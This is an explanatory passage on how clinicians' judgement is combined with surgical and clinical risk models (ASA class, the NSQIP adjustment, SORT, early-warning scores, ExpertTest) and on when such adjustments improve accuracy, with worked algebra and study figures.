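The NSQIP calculator's estimate includes a clinician's opinion even before a surgeon adjusts it. One of its predictors is the patient's ASA class. Class I is for a healthy person, and class V is for someone whom doctors do not expect to survive without the operation. An anaesthetist chooses the class using short definitions such as "severe systemic disease".

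Several studies have measured how often clinicians disagree about the class. El youzouri, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the gap*, had surgeons and anaesthetists at a German hospital independently classify the same 684 patients. The two groups chose the same class for 54% of patients, compared with about 37% expected by chance. This gave a kappa of 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Anaesthetists put 51% of the patients in class III, while surgeons put 29% there and rated most of the others as healthier. Trainees made 90% of the surgical ratings and 70% of the anaesthetic ones, so some of the gap may reflect experience rather than specialty.

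A much larger study, *Discordant American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification between anesthesiologists and surgeons* (Kwa, Cui and colleagues, 2022), compared the classes the two specialties recorded for 46,284 patients in Singapore. They agreed for 67% of patients. The weighted kappa was 0.53, which isn't directly comparable with the German figure because weighting gives partial credit for near misses. When the classes differed, the surgeon's was lower 79% of the time.

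Patients whom the surgeon and anaesthetist classed differently had twice the odds of dying within 30 days. When Kwa and colleagues split this group, the link with death held only where the surgeon had given the lower class. The comparison did not adjust for illness, so it does not show that the anaesthetists were right. The patients whom surgeons rated lower had more heart disease and strokes than those on whom the two agreed, and would have died more often whoever was right.

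Disagreement over a patient's class can affect a risk estimate only if the model treats the two classes differently. The 2013 NSQIP model merged classes I and II, so nearly half of the disagreements in Singapore (7,174 of 15,098) would not have changed its estimates. Another 7,231 were between classes II and III and could have changed them.

Moving a patient up one class should raise the calculator's estimate by much less than raw death rates rise between classes, because patients in higher classes also tend to be older and to have illnesses that the model counts separately. *Tools and scores for general and cardiovascular perioperative risk assessment* (de Moraes, Corrêa and colleagues, 2022) reproduces raw death rates of 0.14% for class II, 1.41% for class III and 11.14% for class IV, roughly a tenfold rise at each step. SORT's factor for the step from II to III was only about four.

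Helkin, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of ASA score misclassification on NSQIP predicted mortality*, examined the effect across their own hospital in New York State. It had been rated "Needs Improvement" because 33 patients had died when the NSQIP model predicted 30.6 deaths. The team reread the charts of the patients who died and of a sample of class III survivors, and judged that many belonged in a different class, usually a higher one. In a simulation with the corrected classes, the model predicted about 33.5 deaths, which eliminated the excess. The step from class III to IV accounted for most of the increase, while the steps from II to III and from IV to V had little effect.

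The team had a reason to hope for this result, and the sampling favoured it. They drew survivors only from patients charted as class III, so they could not find survivors charted as class IV who belonged in III. Correcting those errors would have lowered the predicted total. Still, some of the corrections they made are hard to dispute. One patient charted as class III had a ruptured aortic aneurysm, which the ASA lists as an example of class V. Helkin and colleagues noticed that several of these patients had looked well when they arrived, and concluded that the raters had relied too much on appearance. Appearance concealed a risk in these cases, though it can also reveal one that a calculator misses, as with the frail woman struggling out of her chair.

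NSQIP's rules also create a mismatch, regardless of anyone's skill, between the ASA classes used to build the model and those entered in the calculator. Hospital staff must record the class that the anaesthesia team assigned, so the model was fitted to that team's judgements. In clinic, a surgeon may fill in the calculator before any anaesthetist has seen the patient. If surgeons assign lower classes, their risk estimates will be lower too. A surgeon who then thinks the estimate is too low may use the adjustment to correct an error that came from the ASA entry. A surgeon can also make the opposite error by choosing a higher class because of frailty and then adjusting for frailty, which counts it twice.

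Clearer definitions help clinicians agree on a patient's ASA class. The ASA published examples for each class in 2014, and Abouleish, Vinta and colleagues (2020), in *Improving agreement of ASA physical status class*, added examples written for their own hospital. According to Kwa and colleagues, agreement between that hospital's clinic and its anaesthetists on the day of surgery rose from a kappa of 0.62 to 0.85. Published examples alone have not made ratings consistent. In *Inter-rater variability for the American Society of Anesthesiologists classification*, 1,283 clinicians from 55 countries classified eight written cases in 2022 and 2023, and kappa ranged from 0.26 to 0.42.

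Although ASA class is unreliable, Davenport, Bowe and colleagues (2006), in *National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP) Risk Factors*, found that it strongly predicted death by itself among 5,878 patients in Kentucky. When they added it to the other 59 risk factors that NSQIP then recorded, it did not significantly improve the prediction of death and only modestly improved the prediction of complications. Most of what the anaesthetists knew was already in the record. The calculator uses only about 20 inputs, so ASA class probably contributes more there, by standing in for illnesses that the other inputs omit.

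The same study offers slight evidence that anaesthetists use information about the sickest patients that the other risk factors don't capture. Davenport and colleagues used those other factors to predict which class each patient would receive. Of the patients whom anaesthetists put in class V, 70% died, compared with 56% of those whom the model put there. But the model put only 16 patients in that class.

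A hospital can also benefit from a subjective input. If it records higher ASA classes, its patients appear sicker and its risk-adjusted results improve. *Effect of subjective preoperative variables* raised this concern about the ratings of colorectal patients at 170 NSQIP hospitals. Refitting the model corrects the average weight given to the judgement, but it cannot correct for one hospital that assigns higher classes than the others do to similar patients.

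### Weights that designers choose and weights that data supply

The SAS lets surgeons shift an estimate by a limited amount, in fixed steps. Organ transplant programmes do something similar when they give exception points to a patient whose priority score understates the urgency. In both cases, the size of the change is not based on comparing past judgements with outcomes.

A combined model makes that comparison. The clinician gives a full estimate, and a regression fitted to past patients determines how much weight it should have alongside the tool's. The simplest form is

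logit(combined risk) = a + b × logit(tool's estimate) + c × logit(clinician's estimate)

If clinicians' estimates contained no information that the tool lacked, c would be near zero and the combined risk would follow the tool. If the fitting instead gave a = 0 and b = c = 0.5, a tool's estimate of 7% and a surgeon's estimate of 14% would combine to 10%. Wong and colleagues built a model of this type from SORT and surgical teams' estimates.

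The design requires someone to collect thousands of clinicians' estimates before the outcomes are known. The weights describe the average clinician in that collection, so an unusually good judge gets the same c as a poor one.

### Replacing the estimate

Some systems let the clinician's estimate replace the model's entirely. Trials of transcatheter aortic valve replacement, in which doctors thread a new heart valve through a blood vessel instead of opening the chest, included this option in their entry criteria. The early trials enrolled patients for whom open surgery was dangerous, and the usual measure of that danger was a risk score from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (STS).

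In *Transcatheter versus Surgical Aortic-Valve Replacement in High-Risk Patients* (2011), Smith, Leon and colleagues used an STS score of at least 10% as a guideline, but surgeons at each hospital made the final decision on whether a patient's risk of death within 30 days of open surgery reached 15%. In *Transcatheter Aortic-Valve Replacement with a Self-Expanding Prosthesis* (2014), Adams, Popma and colleagues required two heart surgeons and a cardiologist to estimate the risk at 15% or more, whatever the score.

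Because both trials assigned some of these patients to open surgery, they provide a rough check on the estimates.

| Trial | Surgeons' estimate needed for entry | Average STS score, surgery group | Died within 30 days, surgery group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | 15% or more | 11.7% | 6.5% |
| Adams and colleagues | 15% or more | 7.5% | 4.5% |

In the second trial, the surgeons' minimum estimate of 15% was twice the score's average and more than three times the observed death rate. The score also overestimated deaths, but by much less. Unusually good care at the selected hospitals may explain part of the gap between predicted and observed deaths. The surgeons also had a reason to reach 15%, since patients below it could not join the trial, so their estimates may reflect whom they wanted to enrol more than how many deaths they expected. The overestimate for the group doesn't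 show whether the surgeons correctly identified which patients were at higher risk.

Users can change a category as well as a number. An assessor using a forensic risk tool may move an offender from moderate to high risk, and in AI-supported triage a nurse may change the software's proposed urgency level.

### Risk enhancers

Guidelines on preventing heart disease list facts that may justify revising an estimate, without specifying the size of the revision. American cholesterol guidelines introduced "risk enhancers" in 2018. The doctor first calculated a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. If it was between 7.5% and 20%, the doctor looked for enhancers such as a family history of early heart disease, chronic kidney disease or a condition such as rheumatoid arthritis. An enhancer was a reason to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

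The list limits the reasons a doctor can give, which should prevent some arbitrary changes. But the enhancers have no point values, so two doctors could find the same family history and revise the risk by different amounts. Usually neither would write down a new figure that anyone could check. Some enhancers also overlap with the calculation. Metabolic syndrome, for example, is defined partly by blood pressure and HDL cholesterol, which the doctor has already entered.

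In 2023 the American Heart Association published new equations, called PREVENT, which give most people a lower risk than the 2018 guideline's equations did. A patient who once scored 8%, and was treated because of an enhancer, may now score 4%, so the old thresholds no longer fit. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence leaves more to the doctor. In its 2023 guideline it set a threshold of 10% but told clinicians not to rule out a statin below it if they are concerned that the score underestimates the risk.

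### Nurses' worry and the screening of alerts

Hospitals use early-warning scores to find ward patients who are deteriorating. Nurses measure breathing rate, blood pressure and other vital signs, and a doctor or an emergency team is called if the total score is high. A nurse may also be worried about a patient whose measurements are still normal.

One way to use that worry is to let it override the score. The Royal College of Physicians, which publishes the NEWS2 score used across the National Health Service, tells staff to seek urgent help whenever they are concerned, whatever the total. This override only works upwards, because a nurse who is not worried cannot cancel a high score.

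Nurses' worry can also become an input. Dutch researchers led by Gooske Douw divided it into nine indicators, including agitation and a recovery that is not going as expected, so that nurses could record why they were concerned. An American system called CONCERN instead infers worry from nurses' behaviour, so nurses don't enter an opinion and have no number to exaggerate. Its model uses patterns in their records, such as extra checks of vital signs in the night, weighted using data from past patients. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested CONCERN in a randomised trial across 74 hospital units (*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, 2025). Patients in the units that used it had about a third lower risk of death.

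Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, uses software to estimate each patient's risk of deterioration. Alerts go first to specially trained nurses working remotely, who read the patient's record and decide whether to contact the rapid-response nurse at the hospital. If they decide not to, they in effect move the patient from the high-risk category back to the low-risk one.

Suppose that 20 of 100 alerts are for patients who will deteriorate, and that the reviewing nurses stop 50 alerts, including 2 for those patients. The ward receives the other 50, of which 18 are correct. The proportion of correct alerts rises from 20% to 36%, but two patients who will deteriorate are missed. Reviewers can do nothing for patients whom the software never flagged. They can only lower a patient's risk category, whereas surgeons using the NSQIP adjustment can only raise the estimate.

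*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared Kaiser hospitals before and after they adopted the system. Among patients whose risk reached the alert threshold, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower with the system, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The study evaluated the software, reviewers and response teams together, so it cannot show whether the reviewers stopped the right alerts. To find out, a hospital would have to follow the patients whose alerts the reviewers stopped.

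| Design | Example | Who sets the weight of the judgement? | Do outcomes correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective input | Wells score, ASA class | Developers, usually by fitting to past patients | Yes, if they refit the model |
| Bounded shift | SAS | Designers fix the steps and the clinician picks one | No |
| Combined model | SORT with the team's estimate | A regression on past outcomes | Yes, if researchers refit it |
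| Guided revision | Risk enhancers | The doctor, using a list of reasons | Rarely, as there is seldom a new figure to check |
| Free replacement | Entry to valve trials | The clinician, whose estimate counts in full | Only if someone records both estimates |
| Review of alerts | Kaiser's remote nurses | The reviewer, one alert at a time | Only if someone follows up the stopped alerts |

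## When can a clinician's adjustment make a prediction more accurate?

These designs make sense only if a clinician's judgement adds something to the model's estimate. Research comparing clinical and statistical prediction seems at first to suggest that it doesn't. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and in all but one the statistical method did at least as well.

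In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl extended the comparison of clinical and mechanical prediction to 136 studies. A clinician thinks over the facts about a person informally, perhaps with colleagues, while a mechanical method puts them through a fixed procedure such as an equation. The mechanical method almost always equalled or beat the clinicians. Grove and colleagues published the full meta-analysis in 2000. Meehl, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, later summarised it by saying that clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5% of the studies.

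A 2006 meta-analysis for counselling psychologists found a similar but modest advantage for statistical methods. Across the 48 effect sizes from its most rigorous group of studies, these methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. The gap varied with the kind of prediction and with how much information the clinicians and the formulas had.

The evidence on medical diagnosis is less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found few studies that compared these rules with doctors' own judgement, and the rules were rarely better. No rule both missed fewer diagnoses than the doctors and ruled out the disease in more patients. One possible reason is that a doctor making a diagnosis has usually examined the patient, and the disease is already there to be noticed.

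### The broken leg

Meehl thought that people should sometimes override a formula. In his best-known example, a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. A sensible person who learns that the professor has just broken his leg would abandon that estimate. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data used to build it.

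A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a formula because the fact is certain, it almost determines the outcome, and the direction of its effect is obvious without statistics. The closest surgical equivalent might be a patient who refuses all blood transfusions before an operation that usually involves heavy bleeding.

Frailty is a much weaker reason to adjust the prediction. It is common, it raises the risk of death without making death likely, and the model already captures some of its effect through the patient's age and ASA grade. The surgeon has to judge how much of the effect the model has missed, which is harder than noticing a plaster cast.

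### Losing to a formula while knowing more

The meta-analyses compare a clinician's complete prediction with a formula's. A clinician who adjusts an estimate starts with the formula's prediction and only has to improve it. Even a clinician who weighs blood pressure and age badly could improve it by noticing something relevant that the formula leaves out. Reviews of the research suggest that people are often good at collecting information but poor at combining it.

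*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an artificial numerical example. An outcome is the sum of two factors and some random noise. The first factor, which ranges from −2 to 2, is available to both an algorithm and an expert. The second, which ranges from −1 to 1, is available only to the expert. The algorithm uses the first factor perfectly. The expert uses both factors but registers only whether each is positive or negative, and is also somewhat erratic.

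The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Even the best rescaling of the expert's predictions only reduces their error to 1.92. But those predictions contain some information about the second factor, so a model that used them alongside the first factor could reduce the error to about 1.21, which is lower than the algorithm can achieve alone.

### How much an adjustment must get right

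A little algebra shows when an adjustment improves the Brier score. Let p be the model's estimate for a patient, a the amount the clinician adds to it, and y the outcome (1 or 0). The squared error was (p − y)² and is now (p + a − y)². Subtracting the first from the second leaves a² − 2a(y − p). With E[ ] standing for the average over all patients,

change in Brier score = E[a²] − 2E[a(y − p)]

The adjustments lower the score only if

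E[a(y − p)] > ½E[a²]

The term y − p is the model's error for one patient. Its product with a is positive when the clinician moved the estimate towards what happened. The a² term penalises every adjustment, up or down. Doubling an adjustment doubles the possible benefit but quadruples the penalty.

Suppose clinicians take a group of patients with the same estimated risk, p, and raise each estimate by the same amount, a. This improves accuracy only if the group's event rate is above p + a/2, the halfway point between the old estimate and the new one. For the average hemicolectomy patient, the smaller NSQIP adjustment raises the estimated risk of death from 1.2% to 9.6%, so it improves accuracy only if more than 5.4% of the patients adjusted this way die.

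| Deaths per 1,000 adjusted patients | Change in their Brier score | Effect of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (the model was right) | +0.0071 | Worse |
| 30 | +0.0040 | Worse |
| 54 | 0 | None |
| 96 (the adjusted estimate was right) | −0.0071 | Better |
| 150 | −0.0161 | Better |

The smallest increase the NSQIP calculator offers this patient makes the prediction more accurate only if the patients' real risk is at least four and a half times the model's estimate. Even a difference as important as ASA grade III rather than II would not justify it, since in the SORT model that step would raise a patient's risk from 1.2% to only about 4.7%. The larger adjustment, to 17.9%, is more accurate than the smaller one only if more than about 13.8% of the patients die.

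The break-even point depends on the score and the starting estimate. With the logarithmic score, another common measure, it is about 4.1% instead of 5.4%. If the calculator raises patients to a fixed value of 9.6%, the real risk of a patient who starts at 5% only has to be above 7.3% for the adjustment to improve accuracy.

In Meehl's example, a professor has a 90% predicted chance of going to the cinema but has just broken his leg. Cutting the prediction to zero improves the score if fewer than 45% of people in his condition go, and hardly anyone with a newly broken leg does. If he had a cold instead, and 70% of people with colds still went, cutting the prediction to zero would worsen the score, even though the cold made the outing less likely.

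### Right about the patient, wrong about the number

The algebra also separates what the clinician knows from how a tool uses it. If E[a(y − p)] is above zero, the adjustments tend to point in the right direction, but they improve the score only if E[a(y − p)] is above half of E[a²]. If it falls between those two values, the clinicians are detecting something real, but their adjustments still make the predictions worse.

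In the earlier example, 10,000 hemicolectomy patients had an estimated risk of 1.2%, and 120 died. If surgeons this time pick out 1,000 as especially risky and 30 of them die, the death rate is 3% in that group and 1% among the other 9,000. The surgeons have found a group at three times the risk of the rest, using facts that the model didn't have. If they raise that group's estimated risk to 9.6%, the c-statistic improves from 0.50 to 0.58, but the Brier score for all 10,000 worsens from 0.0119 to 0.0123. Researchers who reported only the c-statistic would count this adjustment as a success.

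A smaller adjustment would have helped. The best adjustment is 1.8 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the group's real rate of 3%, but any adjustment in the same direction of less than 3.6 points, twice that size, would improve the score. The same rule applies to any group whose patients all start with the same estimate, so a clinician who is sure of the direction but unsure of the amount does better to adjust too little than too much.

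If adjustments are in the right direction on average, shrinking them enough will always make the prediction more accurate. The best multiplier is E[a(y − p)] / E[a²], where a is the adjustment, y is the outcome and p is the original prediction. In this example it is 0.21. A combined model does something similar.

A positive average doesn't prove that clinicians have private information, because if the model underestimates everyone's risk, raising every estimate also produces a positive average. To show that clinicians have private information, researchers have to compare patients with the same model inputs.

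### Inconsistency

A clinician whose adjustments are right on average can still make predictions less accurate by being inconsistent. Random variation in the adjustments increases E[a²] without changing E[a(y − p)], so it increases the mean squared error.

In the earlier example of 100 patients with the same 7% estimate, the 30 frail ones had a true risk of 14% and the 70 robust ones 4%. Suppose a surgeon recognises the frail patients every time but is erratic about the number. On some days the surgeon gives a frail patient 6% and on others 22%, and a robust patient gets either 1% or 7%. Each pair of figures averages out to the true risk. The table shows how far different estimates are from the truth, as the mean squared distance in percentage points. (The Brier score depends on this distance plus an amount of chance that no estimate can remove.)

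| Estimate used | Mean squared distance from true risk |
|---|---|
| Model alone, 7% for everyone | 21.0 |
| One surgeon alone | 25.5 |
| Average of two such surgeons | 12.8 |
| Average of one surgeon and the model | 11.6 |

The surgeon's estimates are less accurate than those of a model that gives both kinds of patient the same 7% risk. But averaging the surgeon's estimate with the model's nearly halves the model's error. A second surgeon's estimate helps almost as much, provided the two surgeons don't make the same mistakes on the same patients.

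To show that inconsistency makes experts less accurate, psychologists have fitted a formula to an expert's own past judgements, a technique they call bootstrapping. The formula often predicts better than the expert because it applies the expert's usual reasoning without the day-to-day variation. But it can use only the facts that someone entered, so it would miss a "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the expert could take into account.

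### A test for private information

Alur and colleagues devised ExpertTest, a statistical test of whether experts use information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. It starts from the assumption that they don't. If doctors rely only on the recorded facts and make different decisions for two patients with identical records, they should be no better than a coin toss at matching each decision to the right patient.

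The test checks this in four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded facts are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the doctors' actual decisions across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two decisions. Count the errors again, and repeat the whole exercise many times, for example 1,000.
4. Work out how often the swapped decisions did as well as the real ones. That proportion is, in effect, the p-value, the probability that doctors without extra information would have done this well by luck.

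Two patients have the same record, but one takes a blood thinner that the record omits. The doctor asks about medicines, admits that patient and sends the other home. The first patient then needs an urgent procedure and the second recovers. Swapping the decisions would create two errors, a missed emergency and a needless admission. If the doctor had instead sent the first patient home and admitted the second, swapping would remove both errors. When both patients get the same decision or have the same outcome, swapping doesn't change the number of errors, so the pair provides no evidence about whether the doctor's judgement helped.

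The test can wrongly indicate that an expert has private information if the paired cases are not similar enough. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues created an expert with no private information and paired all 500 cases, including some that were not very similar. The test indicated private information every time, because the expert was responding to differences within the pairs that an algorithm could also have used.

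### Doctors and the Glasgow-Blatchford score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came with bleeding in the digestive tract to the emergency departments of three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, which helps with this decision, runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts: two blood tests, blood pressure, pulse, sex, heart failure, liver disease, fainting and black stools. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

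The researchers treated each admission as a prediction that the patient would have an adverse outcome, meaning an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had such an outcome. In the table, sensitivity is the share of these patients whom the doctor or the rule would admit, and specificity is the share of the other patients whom they would send home.

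| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were right only 55% of the time, and a simple cut-off on the score could reach 79%. But using that cut-off would mean sending home 27% of the patients who went on to have an adverse outcome. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed emergency and an unnecessary night in hospital, which doctors clearly don't. At the cut-off where the score matched the doctors' 99% sensitivity, the doctors' specificity was slightly higher.

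ExpertTest gave strong evidence that the doctors used information beyond the nine facts. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two (p < 0.001). With the 100 closest pairs, the split was five to one and the p-value was 0.061, so the test needed a large sample to produce a clear result.

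The score divides measurements such as haemoglobin into bands, so doctors might simply have been using the exact values. The researchers therefore paired patients on those values instead. No two patients were identical, but the 1,000 closest pairs gave a similar result, 36 to six.

One weakness is that admission can affect the outcome, because only a patient in hospital can have an urgent hospital procedure. The researchers argue that this matters less here because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and because they could see whether discharged patients came back. But they could see returns only to the same hospital system.

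The doctors may also be drawing on ordinary facts rather than intuition, such as the patient's age or whether the patient takes a blood thinner. Neither is among the nine facts, but a longer form could include both. The result shows that no algorithm limited to these nine facts could replace the doctors' judgement, though one with more facts might.

### Which patients benefit

The 2023 test showed that doctors had extra information, but not which patients it helped. Alur, Laine and colleagues looked for those patients in the same data in their 2024 follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They first tried grouping patients with identical records, but this split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most of them too small to draw conclusions from.

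They then divided patients into seven groups whose members were merely indistinguishable to shallow decision trees, a kind of algorithm that sorts patients using at most three questions in a row. No such tree could usefully divide a group further. If doctors' decisions still matched outcomes within a group, the doctors were adding something that these trees could not.

Among 724 patients the researchers had set aside for testing, the doctors' decisions remained informative within groups, most of all in the fourth. They added nothing in the highest-risk group, because the doctors admitted everyone in it.

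This suggests asking for a doctor's judgement only where it helps. In one policy, the doctor decided for the fourth of seven groups, and a fixed rule was used for the other six, which made up 86% of the decisions. Sensitivity was 97.4%, and 53.6% of patients without an adverse outcome were admitted unnecessarily, compared with 77.0% when doctors made all the decisions. Per 100 patients, that is roughly 14 fewer unnecessary admissions and one more missed adverse outcome. The researchers caution that guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%. They also compared 2,187 possible policies on the same 724 patients, so those that looked best would probably do somewhat worse on new patients.

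In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) applied the same method to the diagnosis of collapsed lung from chest X-rays. Algorithms often did better than doctors on average, but doctors' judgement could improve on the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients, a group that could be identified in advance.

### Why information may not improve the estimate

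In the bleeding study, the doctors' extra information did not clearly improve the predictions overall. Alur and colleagues used a regression within each of the seven groups to find the best weight for the doctors' decisions. The mean squared error, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the Brier score, was 0.136 (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.154) with the decisions and 0.144 (0.128 to 0.161) without them. The intervals overlapped heavily. A larger sample might show a real gain, but probably a small one.

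A decision to admit is only a yes or no, which helps to explain how such strong evidence of doctors' private information can come with so little improvement in prediction. If doctors admit a share q of a group, and the rate of adverse outcomes is d higher among those admitted than among the rest, then using the decision lowers the Brier score by q(1 − q)d². If doctors admit 86% of the group and the difference is 20 percentage points, the score falls by only 0.005. If they admit half the group, the same difference lowers it by 0.010. Asking doctors for a probability might reveal more of what they know.

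A positive result from ExpertTest therefore does not show that any particular override feature will work. The doctors in this study admitted patients or sent them home rather than adjusting a number, and the researchers decided afterwards how much weight those decisions deserved. A surgeon using the NSQIP adjustment has to accept the weight its designers chose.

Testing the NSQIP adjustment the same way would also take many more patients. Of 1,000 pairs of patients with a 1.2% risk of death, only about 24 would contain one death and one survivor. If surgeons adjusted one estimate in ten, about four of those 24 pairs would also have different adjustment settings, and only those four could provide evidence. Pairs of patients who match on all of the calculator's 20 or so inputs would be hard to find, although researchers could pair patients by their estimated risk instead.

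With enough patients, the surgeons who picked out a group with a 3% death rate would pass the test, because they can tell which patients are at higher risk. But each time they used the button to raise one of those patients' estimates to 9.6%, they would make it less accurate.

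## Does the surgical team's judgement add to surgical risk models?

Two studies have combined surgical teams' judgements with a model's predictors in the same equation. Adding judgement improved the prediction of death in the larger study but made no measurable difference to the prediction of complications in the smaller one. Other studies have compared surgeons' estimates with a model's without combining them, which shows which estimates are more accurate but not whether surgeons' judgement adds information missing from the model.

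### The SNAP-2 study

Wong and colleagues collected their data in SNAP-2: EPICCS, a project that covered 274 hospitals for about a week in each country in 2017. Before each operation, the patient's surgeons and anaesthetists estimated the risk of death within 30 days by choosing one of six ranges: under 1%, 1% to 2.5%, 2.6% to 5%, 5.1% to 10%, 10.1% to 50%, or over 50%. They also recorded how they had reached their estimate. The outcome was death in hospital within 30 days, which occurred in 317 of the 22,631 patients.

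The researchers tested unaided judgement on the 17,845 patients whose teams reported relying only on clinical judgement, the ASA grade or both. Of these patients, 188 died. The study design did not prevent teams from seeing a model's estimate.

| Estimate | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team's judgement | 0.886 | 0.858 to 0.914 |
| SORT | 0.900 | 0.877 to 0.923 |
| Both combined | 0.920 | 0.899 to 0.940 |

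The difference between the teams and SORT could easily be due to chance (p = 0.309). The combined model did better than either, and its small gain over SORT is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). The researchers had already lowered the combined model's figure to correct for testing it on the same patients used to fit it.

The combined model improved more on the teams' estimates, from 0.886 to 0.920, than on SORT, but the smaller gain over SORT is better evidence that the teams' judgement added information. Teams had only six ranges to choose from, so they gave many patients the same answer, and each tied pair counts as half right. SORT separates patients within a range, so some of the gain over the teams comes from its finer scale.

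### The combined model, worked through

The combined model is a logistic regression with two ingredients:

logit(risk of death) = −6.403 + 0.04028 × (SORT risk in %) + amount for the team's answer

The table gives the amount for each answer and the resulting risk for patients whom SORT puts at 1%, 5% and 20%.

| Team's answer | Amount added | SORT 1% | SORT 5% | SORT 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
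| 1% to 2.5% | 1.487 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 2.6% to 5% | 2.365 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| 5.1% to 10% | 3.074 | 3.6% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| 10.1% to 50% | 4.156 | 9.9% | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| Over 50% | 5.028 | 20.8% | 23.6% | 36.1% |

For a patient with a SORT risk of 5%, the SORT term is 5 × 0.04028, or 0.201. If the team thinks the risk is under 1%, then

logit = −6.403 + 0.201 + 0 = −6.202

odds = e^(−6.202) ≈ 0.0020

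probability ≈ 0.2%

If the team instead answers 5.1% to 10%, the logit is −6.202 + 3.074 = −3.128, the odds are about 0.044 and the probability is about 4.2%. This combined risk is about 21 times the other patient's, although both patients have the same SORT estimate.

The team's answer dominates this model, partly because the researchers entered the SORT estimate as a percentage and not as its logit. As a result, raising a patient's SORT risk from 1% to 20% only about doubles the odds of death in the combined model, although the odds rise 25-fold on SORT's own scale. Most patients had low SORT risks, with half at 0.4% or less, and the SORT term hardly varies in that range.

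The amounts in the table may therefore overstate how much information the teams' judgement added to SORT. A patient at 2% on SORT is at much higher risk than one at 0.2%, but the SORT term is almost the same for both. Teams probably considered the same age and illness that SORT includes, so their answers would account for some of the difference in risk that the SORT term misses. The improvement in AUROC over SORT is more reliable evidence that judgement adds information, because rescaling SORT's estimates would not change how they rank patients.

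### Why the combined model mostly lowers estimates

At a SORT risk of 5%, four of the six answers a team can give produce a combined estimate below 5%. Even if the team puts the risk at 5.1% to 10%, the combined estimate is 4.2%. Both SORT and the teams predicted too many deaths, and fitting the regression to the observed outcomes corrected for this.

Wong and colleagues found that most of the combined model's advantage over the teams' estimates came from correctly lowering patients' risk estimates. They measured this with the net reclassification improvement, which compares how many patients' estimates move in the right direction with how many move in the wrong one. Almost 99% of the patients survived, so a method that lowers inflated estimates will do well on this measure. Recalibrating the teams' estimates without using SORT could have achieved some of the improvement.

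The same caution applies to their comparison of net benefit, which counts the deaths among patients labelled high-risk and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. The combined model had a higher net benefit than SORT at almost every threshold for "high risk". But the researchers had fitted the combined model to these patients, while SORT was developed on earlier patients and overestimated the risk in this group, so the comparison does not separate the value of judgement from the value of recalibration.

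A fixed upward adjustment like the SAS cannot lower anyone's estimate, but a learned weight can have a larger effect. In the combined model, changing the team's answer from under 1% to 5.1–10% multiplies the predicted odds of death by about 22, compared with about nine for SAS 2 in the average hemicolectomy patient. This doesn't inflate the total number of predicted deaths because the model gives very low estimates, often about 0.2%, to patients whose teams are unworried.

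The frail 82-year-old woman had a SORT risk of 7% and an assumed true risk of 14%. If her team chooses 10.1% to 50%, the combined model gives her a risk of about 12%. If it chooses 5.1% to 10%, the model gives her 4.5%, which is further from her true risk than SORT's 7%. Although the combined model's step sizes come from outcome data, its estimate still jumps sharply when the team's choice crosses 10%.

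The teams' estimates may also have changed the outcomes. Wong and colleagues point out that a team worried about a patient may take extra precautions, such as booking critical care. If these precautions save the patient, the team's high estimate looks mistaken. They suggest getting estimates from clinicians who aren't involved in the patient's care, although these clinicians might miss what the treating team had noticed.

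### Testing the combined model on other patients

The public SORT website has included the clinician's estimate since 2020, and NCEPOD recommends that senior decision-makers provide it. The weights are based on estimates from 2017, given by whichever members of the team provided them, so they may not suit estimates from senior clinicians.

Within SNAP-2, the combined model's AUROC ranged from 0.87 for heart and chest surgery to 0.95 for gynaecology and urology. Its calibration was good in most specialties but poor for the 674 patients having vascular surgery. All these results come from the patients used to build the model, so they don't show how it performs elsewhere.

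Few tests on new patients seem to have been published. *Validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) and SORT v2* compared the original and combined versions in patients having surgery for pancreatic cancer. Both had an AUC of 0.98, so the clinician's estimate had almost no room to improve on the original version's ranking. Both also predicted fewer deaths than occurred, whereas in SNAP-2 the original version had predicted too many.

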